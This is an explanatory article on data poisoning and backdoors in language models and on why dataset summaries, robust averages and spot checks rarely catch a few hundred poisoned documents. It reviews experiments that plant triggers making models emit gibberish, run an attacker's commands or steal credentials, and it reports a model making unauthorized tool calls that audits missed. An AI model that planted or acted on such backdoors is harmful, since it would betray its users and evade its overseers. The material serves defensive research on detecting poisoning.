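# Can Aggregate Dataset Summaries Catch Sparse Data Poisoning and Rare Triggers?

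## What are dataset summaries, sparse poisoning and rare triggers?

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a training set to change what the trained model does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable because their developers train them on text from the public web. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions or trillions of tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone with a blog can write something that ends up in this training data. Poisoning predates language models, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

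Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary performance tests usually expose it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour that the model shows only in response to a trigger, which is a particular string, pattern or kind of input.

Suppose a prankster wants a chatbot to answer in limericks whenever a prompt contains the string "plum-kettle-88". The prankster puts up a few hundred web pages, each with some ordinary prose about gardening or bus timetables, followed by the string and then a limerick. A developer's crawler collects these pages along with hundreds of millions of others. If the attack works, the finished model answers a question about buses normally, but answers with a limerick when the same question includes the string. A tester who doesn't know the string has no reason to suspect anything.

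*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the same set-up in symbols. The attacker picks a trigger t, a function g that inserts it into a prompt x to give g(x, t), and a target response y\*. The developer then trains on the clean set combined with a poisoned set of pairs (g(x, t), y\*). The attacker wants the model to give y\* on triggered inputs and behave normally on all others. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which it behaves normally. They also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given strings that resemble the trigger, such as plum-kettle-89. When near-trigger accuracy is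 high, a tester who guesses almost the right string learns very little.

A trigger is rare if clean data seldom or never contain it. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare to succeed, because one that turned up in normal use would damage the model's performance and make users suspicious. A rare trigger need not be a strange string. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding assistant that inserts security holes only when it recognises American habits of writing code, or only when two separate conditions hold at once. Each part of such a trigger may be common even though the combination is rare.

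### What counts as a dataset summary

A dataset summary is any description much smaller than the dataset and computed over all or much of it. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) gives the nearest published definition. It describes a "data measurement" as a number that quantifies some property of the data, follows from the data's composition, and builds on units such as words, sentences or images. The paper also borrows a distinction from physics that matters for poisoning. An extensive quantity, such as length, grows with the amount of material, while an intensive one, such as temperature, does not depend on it. The number of pages that contain plum-kettle-88 is extensive, so adding a billion clean pages doesn't change it. The share of pages that contain it is intensive, and every clean page added makes it smaller.

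The simplest summaries average a score over documents, such as length, toxicity or perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *Data Understanding Survey* (2025) traces the practice back to the early days of databases and statistical software, when analysts described data by their centre and spread. Averages are easy to compute and have everyday uses. For example, Mitchell and colleagues describe a dataset builder who compares average sentence length across successive batches to decide which sources to keep sampling.

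A covariance matrix records how pairs of features vary together. If a model turns each document into a list of 1,000 numbers (an embedding), the matrix has about half a million distinct entries, however many documents the corpus contains. It therefore contains far more information than an average does, including the directions in which documents differ most.

Frequency tables count words, document lengths, exact duplicates, and n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools that do this for corpora of several terabytes. They could not hold every ten-token run in memory, so they hashed the runs into a table of fixed size and accepted that different runs sometimes share a slot. Breakdowns by topic, language or source, such as the share of documents from each web domain, are frequency tables with broader categories.

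A person or a model reads the random samples, and how much the reader catches depends heavily on what the reader is looking for. For example, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a training run in which a model made tool calls it had no authority to make. The researchers gave 409 transcripts, a 1% sample, to Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content. It flagged 13, none of which contained the unauthorized calls. Claude Haiku stood in for a human auditor on a 1% spot check. Using the best of several prompts, it raised 22 flags, one of which was correct. The researchers think a reviewer told to look for odd tool calls would probably have found them.

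Written documentation is the least numerical kind of dataset summary. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) asks a dataset's creators to answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists copyright holders among the people this summary should help. Neither document is meant to catch poisoning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover some of what a security reviewer needs and that a few added questions would supply the rest. That may be true of provenance, but it is harder to believe of a few hundred poisoned pages that the creators don't suspect are there.

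The users of these summaries are builders choosing sources, developers deciding whether to train on a corpus they have downloaded, regulators, rightsholders and, more recently, security auditors. They rely on summaries because the datasets are too large to read. The Pile, a public corpus that Elazar and colleagues examined, has about 286 billion tokens in 211 million documents. At one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 1,750 years to read it. Another corpus they examined, mC4-en, has 3.9 billion documents. A language model can process text much faster than a person, but someone must still decide what it should look for and what to do with its false alarms.

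### Detection, localisation and trigger recovery

"Catching" poison can mean telling that a dataset is poisoned (detection), identifying which documents are poisoned (localisation), or working out the trigger (trigger recovery).

A test can sometimes detect that a dataset contains anomalies even when it is impossible to identify them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a large collection of measurements, nearly all of them pure noise and a small fraction slightly raised. They find combinations of rarity and strength for which a test can reliably detect that some measurements are raised, although nobody can tell which. One of their examples is the early stage of a biological attack, when a few districts report slightly more of some symptom than usual but no single district looks alarming. A developer in that position would know that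 the corpus contained bad examples but not which ones to delete.

Localisation has the added difficulty of false positives. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that a test wrongly flags. With 260 million clean documents, a rate of one in a thousand means 260,000 are wrongly flagged.

When the trigger is a fixed string, recovering it almost solves localisation, because one search of the corpus returns every page that contains it. But some poisoned models have no such string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested an existing audit that elicits text from a model, collects recurring strings as candidate triggers and scores them. The test covered 18 models that an attacker had biased across a whole task without an explicit trigger, eight clean models, and a few models with explicit triggers. All 15 strings that the audit labelled as possible triggers came from models with explicit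 triggers. It flagged none of the 18 biased models, which scored no higher than the clean ones. A failed search for a trigger is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

The tasks also differ in what the investigator has to work with. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has a model's weights but none of its training data, perhaps because the attacker deleted the poisoned part. That auditor can attempt detection and trigger recovery, but not localisation, because there are no documents to search. By contrast, NIST describes poison forensics, in which investigators who have caught an attack in a deployed model trace it back to the training examples responsible.

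### The Huber contamination model

Statisticians worked on bad data long before anyone trained a language model. Their standard description, as *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) calls it, is the one that Peter Huber put forward in 1964. Each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

P is the distribution of clean data, Q is a distribution that an adversary chooses, and ε is the contamination share. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, describe a biased coin that is flipped for each document. With probability ε it lands on "outlier" and the document comes from Q; otherwise the document comes from P. In the limerick example, P produces ordinary web pages, and Q produces pages that contain plum-kettle-88 and a verse.

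As Bateni and Dalalyan say, P, Q and ε are all unknown in general. For web text, not knowing P is probably the biggest problem. Clean data in the relevant sense include spam, garbled tables and half-translated advertisements, so a page can be very odd and still come from P.

The model fits poisoning only loosely. Its number of outliers is random, while an attacker who uploads 250 pages fixes the number at 250. This mismatch is small, because a model with an expected count of 250 would usually give between about 220 and 280 outliers. Bateni and Dalalyan also describe a variant with a fixed limit on the number of outliers, and its worst-case errors are closely related to those of the original model. A more serious gap is that Huber's adversary chooses Q without seeing the clean sample. In adversarial contamination, the strongest version that Bateni and Dalalyan list, the adversary inspects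 the whole clean sample before deciding which points to overwrite and with what. This adversary can do at least as much harm as the one in the fixed-count version of Huber's model, so anything a defender cannot achieve against the weaker adversary is also impossible against the stronger one. A guarantee proved against the weaker adversary, however, may not hold against the stronger one.

### A fixed count and a fixed share

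Write n for the number of documents and k for the number of poisoned ones, so that ε = k/n. Much of robust statistics holds ε constant while n grows, and the number of bad observations then grows in proportion. Earlier work on poisoning in pretraining did the same; Souly and colleagues cite a study that gave the attacker 0.1% of the data. Their own experiments, in which 250 documents sufficed for models of very different sizes, are the reason to hold k constant instead. The two assumptions part company quickly:

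| Documents in the corpus (n) | Poisoned documents if ε = 0.1% | Share poisoned if k = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 26 million | 26,000 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 260 million | 260,000 | 1 in 1.04 million |
| 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 1 in 10.4 million |

In sparse poisoning, shown in the right-hand column, k stays roughly fixed while n grows and ε goes to zero. In diffuse poisoning, the attacker alters a large share of the documents, each only slightly. Here ε stays large, and detection is difficult because Q lies close to P.

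Statistics has a literature on vanishing contamination, where ε shrinks towards zero. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* reports that statisticians commonly treat the data as clean in this case. That is often reasonable for estimating the average of P, because so few outliers may barely change the estimate, but it ignores the very outliers an auditor is trying to find. Work on sparse signals is closer to what an auditor needs. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) frames detection as a test of pure P against the mixture, and allows ε, P and Q all to change with the sample size.

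### The running example

The example used from here on is a corpus of 260 billion tokens, divided into 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, of which 250 are poisoned. This makes ε equal to 250/260,000,000, or roughly one in a million. These figures are close to real ones. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens, and The Pile is of similar size. Their poisoned documents were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of all tokens, compared with about 0.0001% in the example.

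An auditor who draws 10,000 documents at random from this corpus has about a 1% chance of drawing at least one poisoned page. To have a 95% chance, the auditor must draw about 3.1 million documents, and must then recognise on sight that the page is poisoned.

A summary can still catch very rare documents if the auditor knows what to count. Elazar and colleagues counted documents containing only blank space and found 81 in a collection of 2.3 billion, far fewer than one in a million. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know what to count. It is unclear whether every summary must miss a signal as small as 250 documents in 260 million, or whether only the summaries in common use do.

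## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

The running example takes its figure of 250 documents from the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, who trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal and consider it a good use of a fixed computing budget. To change the amount of data without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double their usual amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the data, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 runs.

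The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. According to Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, the team chose gibberish because researchers can measure it right after pretraining, while they can reliably measure a behaviour such as writing insecure code only after further training. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity per token of the two sets of continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity because it is hard to predict. After reading the outputs, the team counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

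Models of every size reliably acquired the backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. With 250, the increase in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest.

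The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the end results would be the same if the threshold varied between 100 and 250 across model sizes. The curves recorded during training narrow this down. In Anthropic's charts of the runs with 500 documents, perplexity rises together in all four model sizes, between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, and finishes at similar levels. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity starts to climb later than the others', about three quarters of the way through, and ends about 240 above normal, while the larger models end roughly 400 to 500 above. The climb begins after the smallest model has seen 150 to 250 poisoned documents and after the two largest have seen 100 to 125. The larger models thus needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents, although they trained on far more clean text. For them, 100 documents seems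 to have been only just too few.

In the main runs, the model grew along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that dilution by clean text could therefore have made the attack harder while the added parameters made it easier, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs on half and double the usual data are evidence against much dilution, because the attack's success rate rose at about the same number of poisoned documents in all of them. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest model sizes.

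### Varying the clean data separately

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that took less compute, which let them test more settings. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from the middle of training. Starting from the halfway checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they resumed training and planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far and hardly at all on how much clean text had come between them.

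In a related test, the researchers trained checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway, and from almost the end on only poisoned samples. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. A batch is the group of samples that a model processes before each update of its parameters. At 1,024 samples per batch, four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, many more than 250. The higher concentration of poison in each batch may account for part of the gap. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, the number of poisoned documents is a proxy for the number of those updates, and the two match only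 when the poison is thinly spread, as it would be on the web.

The same team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

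An equation that they fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs describes how weak the dependence on dataset size is:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Here n is the number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones. Solving for the k that gives a success rate s yields

k ≈ ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9).

The required number of poisoned examples, k, grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of training examples, n. For a success rate of 80%, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises k by about 17%. The equation is less useful for estimating k itself, because the printed constants give 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than were needed in the experiments. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

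The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, affected the threshold more than the amount of clean data did. When the team lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, with the dataset size held at 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. So the threshold is "near-constant" when clean data are added and nothing else changes, but changing other training settings can easily move it by a factor of four.

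### An older result and a newer one

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) had already found this pattern in models that learn to match images with captions. The trigger was a small patch in the image. Carlini and Terzis measured the backdoor's strength by comparing how similar the model's internal representations were for two patched images and for two ordinary ones. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million images. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at two and three million.

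The weakening suggests that a fixed number of poisoned documents does not work at every corpus size. Adding clean data can remove the backdoor if the attacker is only just above the threshold, though it makes no difference if the attacker is well above it. The 250 documents in the language-model runs may be close to the threshold, given how late the smallest model responded, and a much larger corpus might dilute them too far. This is a guess by analogy, since no run in that study used more than 260 billion tokens. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. They never succeeded with a model of 1 million parameters, succeeded erratically at 5 million, and succeeded every time at 30 million.

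In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate backdoor, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. They used the poisoned examples to train it to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, while still doing the requested work. Across 161 runs, they combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations with 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000.

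This is good evidence that a high share cannot make up for a low count. The evidence is weaker that share is irrelevant once the count is high enough. Pallakonda and colleagues write that grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend, but their figures show a rise with one dip. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison, in 22 of 48 with 25% to 35%, in 6 of 17 with 35% to 45%, and in 17 of 20 with 55% to 65%. Some rise is unavoidable because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with more poison tended to have a higher share of it. The design cannot fully separate the effects of count and share, and runs with more clean data also trained for more steps.

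Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. In one set-up, with 2,000 poisoned examples and 2,386 clean ones, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer could not have told the runs apart by watching the loss.

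### How the number changes with the behaviour

Some backdoors need far fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train and attach to an existing model. An attack became reliable with 23 poisoned examples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough on a 7-billion-parameter one. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger and reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that attacks in fine-tuning studies regularly succeed with few poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data.

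In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They tried two triggers, a string that never occurs in ordinary text and an ordinary-looking kind of file path. Their main measure favors the attacker, because they gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once.

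With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The researchers then tested lower rates for the rare string, down to 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 documents. At that lowest rate, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of about 1,000 prompts, or roughly 14, and in 0.07% of single attempts. It ran the command on no prompts without the trigger. With twenty times as much poison, it ran the command on 0.8% of prompts. The researchers did one run at each rate and attributed the lower result at the higher rate to noise.

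The backdoor did leave a trace at one part in 200,000, and an attacker with many chances might be able to use it. But while 420,000 poisoned tokens had an unmistakable effect on a 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiments, slightly more poisoned text in a smaller corpus left the agent almost unaffected. The agents were smaller than that model, their task was harder, and the backdoor had to last through three further stages of training.

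Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates, with a Chinchilla-optimal corpus for each model size. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never ran the command at any size. But these documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much poisoned text as in the gibberish experiments. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If only the share of poisoned documents mattered, the success rate should fall steadily with size, because the corpus grew from 15 to 100 billion tokens. It should stay level if only the count mattered, or rise if larger models also learn faster. The results fit neither pattern, and the noise is large enough to explain why. At the 0.1% rate, with about ten times as many poisoned documents, three runs of the middle model gave success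 rates between 0.3% and 9.4%. These experiments therefore don't show whether count or share governs this kind of backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Stage and model | Poisoned examples and outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Fine-tuning an adapter, 1.5 billion parameters | 23 for reliable success | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 for a success rate above 80% | Souly and colleagues |
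| Gibberish | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 fail, 250 succeed | Souly and colleagues |
| Theft of credentials | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | None succeed below 750, many from about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's command, rare-string trigger | Pretraining followed by clean training, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 give 1.4%, about 500,000 give 10.5% | Hu and colleagues |

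The definitions of success differ from row to row, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared. The counts range from tens to hundreds of thousands, so no single number describes how much poison a backdoor needs. The amount greatly affects an auditor's chance of finding poison in a random sample. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly miss all 250 poisoned ones, but it would include about ten if the poisoning rate were 0.1%.

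The evidence supports only the claim that, for a given behaviour and training recipe, adding clean data does little to raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers have seen this over a hundredfold range of clean data in fine-tuning, a sixtyfold range for image models, and a fortyfold range in pretraining, where the model usually grew as well. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical mechanism for this. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

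The idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters may not hold at all for attacks that have no trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Larger models got proportionally more text, so at a fixed rate the largest model saw twenty times as much poison as the smallest. Yet the shift in preference was roughly the same across sizes, most clearly at the higher rates. If only the count mattered, the larger models should have shifted further, unless the effect had already levelled off. One plausible reason is that ordinary web pages also discuss well-known companies, which could dilute the poison's effect, whereas no clean page contains a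 rare trigger. Damage to general quality also seems to depend on the poisoned share of the data, according to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

The counts above include only documents that end up in the training data, not failed attempts to plant them. From simulated injections into crawled web pages, Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through public comment sections would get through crawling and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible for an attacker with automated tools.

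### When clean data help the attacker

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German. Every prompt in this set included the trigger, the name Michael. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar examples without the name or the tendency, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The extra training steps do not explain this, because training for equally long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German answers.

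They propose that clean examples help the model associate the German answers with the name. In the poisoned set, the task and the name always occur together, and the model tends to associate the answers with the task instead. Clean examples of the same task without the name make the name a better predictor of the German answers. Consistent with this, unrelated clean data did not create the effect and somewhat weakened it. The backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, in which the trigger brought out a 19th-century persona, 600 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones produced the persona in 77% of one model's responses, compared with 8% for 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size.

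Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect in their agent. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the agent stole credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Where poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 successful runs stayed within that limit. The clean conversations trained the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent, which kept the backdoor hidden. Clean documents always outnumber poisoned ones in a web corpus, so an attacker gets this help without any extra work. It also means that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may see no effect, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor as part of the full corpus.

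### Which backdoors survive later training

Developers train models further after pretraining, so a backdoor threatens users only if it survives those later stages. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text. The backdoors all started with success rates close to 100%, which then fell slowly, at speeds that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In one run, near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, quickly returned to almost 100%. The clean text weakened the backdoor but also made it respond more exactly to its trigger, so it was less likely to be found by accident. Clean data had more effect in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate to nearly zero.

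The team then imitated safety training. They fine-tuned the models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly removed it from the Pythia model. But the examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't suspect a German backdoor has no reason to write them. The result applies best to backdoors that unlock harmful answers, since ordinary safety training already targets those.

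Other results conflict on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs until clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, but their backdoor barely changed. With the file-path trigger, the success rate of their 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Their preference pairs dealt with general safety and may not have covered command-line use.

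Model size also doesn't consistently predict how well a planted behavior survives later training. The largest agent had the highest success rate after all the clean stages, but Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the planted preference in their smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones.

Later training can even make a backdoor trigger more often. Immediately after pretraining, the three 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues ran the command on an average of 30% of prompts with the file path, and one of them did so on only 1.3%. The models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, after which even the weakest of the three ran the command on 84% of prompts.

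## Why can so few documents change the model but not the averages?

Statisticians measure an estimate's fragility by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. If seven documents have lengths of 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900 words, the mean and median are both 600. Replacing the 900 with 900,000 raises the mean to about 129,000, and a larger replacement could raise it without limit. One bad value can do this in a list of any length, so the mean's breakdown point for n values is 1/n, which approaches zero as the list grows.

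The median, or middle value, stays at 6 when the 9 becomes 9,000, and even when the 7 and the 8 do too. It becomes 9,000 only after a fourth replacement. In a long list, an attacker must control about half of the values to move the median arbitrarily far.

An attacker has no reason to distort the mean, even though it looks vulnerable to 250 documents by this standard. In the running example, a single document of 260 billion tokens would double the average length, but it would also be the easiest document in the corpus to find. A backdoor needs only documents of ordinary length. Many scores also have a fixed range, which limits how far a few documents can move the mean. If toxicity runs from 0 to 1, 250 documents can shift its mean over 260 million documents by at most about one millionth.

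### The worst-case error of a robust average

The breakdown point does not measure how large an estimate's error is before the estimate breaks down. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) recommends Huber's model because it lets statisticians calculate the worst error for each value of ε. Diakonikolas and Kane give the results for the mean in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019).

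Suppose first that the clean data are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Even with unlimited data, no method can then guarantee an error smaller than the order of ε. Two bell curves whose centres lie about ε apart overlap almost completely. Given data from either curve, the adversary can add outliers where the other curve is higher. The two resulting mixtures can be made identical, so collecting more data does not help identify the true centre.

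In one dimension, the median achieves this limit. If 250 poisoned documents all score above the middle, they move the median up by 125 places in a sorted list of 260 million. If the scores follow a bell curve, they are densely packed near the median, so it shifts by about 0.0000012 standard deviations.

The limit is worse if the analyst knows only that the clean data have bounded covariance, meaning that their standard deviation is at most σ in any direction. The unavoidable error is then of the order of σ√ε, because rare, extreme values may be genuine. Suppose one clean document in a million scores 1,000 standard deviations above the rest. Such documents raise the true mean by a thousandth of a standard deviation, but the analyst cannot tell them from planted ones, so either keeping or dropping them could be wrong. In the running example, √ε is also about a thousandth. A trimmed mean, which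 drops the most extreme values before averaging, achieves an error of the order of σ√ε.

Averages are also harder to estimate when there are many features. Diakonikolas and Kane show that taking the median of each feature separately can give a total error of ε√d for d features. Tukey's median, which considers every direction at once, avoids the factor √d but is impractical to compute. Faster algorithms have since come within a factor of √log(1/ε) of an error of order ε, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) aims to remove that factor.

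These refinements matter when a few percent of the data are bad. When one in a million data points is bad, the extra factor in the earlier fast methods is less than four, and even the feature-by-feature median of a 1,000-number embedding is off by only about 0.00003 standard deviations. Ordinary sampling error is about √(d/n), which is 0.002 for the same embedding even without poison.

Robust statistics can therefore estimate the average of the clean data accurately despite 250 poisoned documents, but this doesn't help an auditor find them. An accurate average doesn't protect the model either, because a language model learns which token is likely to come next after a particular piece of text, not what the average document looks like.

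### Contamination among the documents that contain the trigger

Suppose that k poisoned documents and m clean ones contain the trigger. The local contamination is the poisoned share of these documents alone:

k / (k + m).

The corpus size, n, doesn't appear in this formula. No clean page in the running example contains plum-kettle-88, so m = 0 and the local contamination is 100%. It would still be 100% if the developer added a trillion clean pages without the string.

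The training objective shows why this share matters. Training minimises a total loss, which is a sum over documents, and the sum splits into two parts:

total loss = loss on documents without the trigger + loss on documents with it.

A model that stores a separate prediction for each context, like a lookup table, can minimise each part of the loss without affecting the other. Its best prediction after the trigger matches the observed frequency, so it gives a limerick with probability k/(k+m). Clean pages without the trigger don't change this probability because they affect only the other part of the loss.

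Robust statistics cannot help here either. A median over the documents that contain the trigger breaks down once the poisoned documents (k) outnumber the clean ones (m). When m = 0, as with plum-kettle-88, the 250 poisoned documents are only one in a million of the corpus but are all of the documents that contain the trigger.

### Why a network needs hundreds of examples

A lookup table would need only one poisoned page, but the models in the pretraining experiments needed more than 100. Part of the reason is probably that a network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, and each update changes them only slightly. It may therefore need a series of updates in a row, as Souly and colleagues suspect.

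A single page is also ambiguous. If it discusses tomatoes, contains plum-kettle-88 and ends in a limerick, the tomatoes could explain the limerick as well as the string could. More pages with the same string but different prose rule out the other explanations. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents began with up to 1,000 characters from a different ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The trigger was the only specific text the documents shared.

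Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this intuition into a theorem about classifiers with two possible labels. In their set-up, an attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger and gives them the other label. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / a,

where a is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure, and δ is the chance of an unlucky draw of examples. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

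The number of clean examples doesn't appear here either, because of how the proof works. For almost any draw of this many poisoned examples, every classifier in the family that fits them all also misclassifies nearly all other triggered inputs. Clean data may influence which of these classifiers the learner picks, but they all contain the backdoor. One poisoned example wouldn't be enough, because a flexible family includes many classifiers that fit that example and still classify other triggered inputs correctly.

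This matches the near-constant count in form, but it does not predict the figure of 250. A large network has a very large VC dimension, so the formula gives a number of examples far higher than the experiments needed. That number is sufficient but may not be necessary. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the learner fits every training example perfectly. A language model in pretraining doesn't do this, and it could underfit a handful of odd pages.

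### Memorisation capacity

The theorem also requires the family to have room for the backdoor, which Manoj and Blum measure by memorisation capacity. This capacity counts separate groups of inputs that clean data never produce. It is the largest number of such groups to which the family can assign any combination of labels while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1. It lies between zero and the VC dimension.

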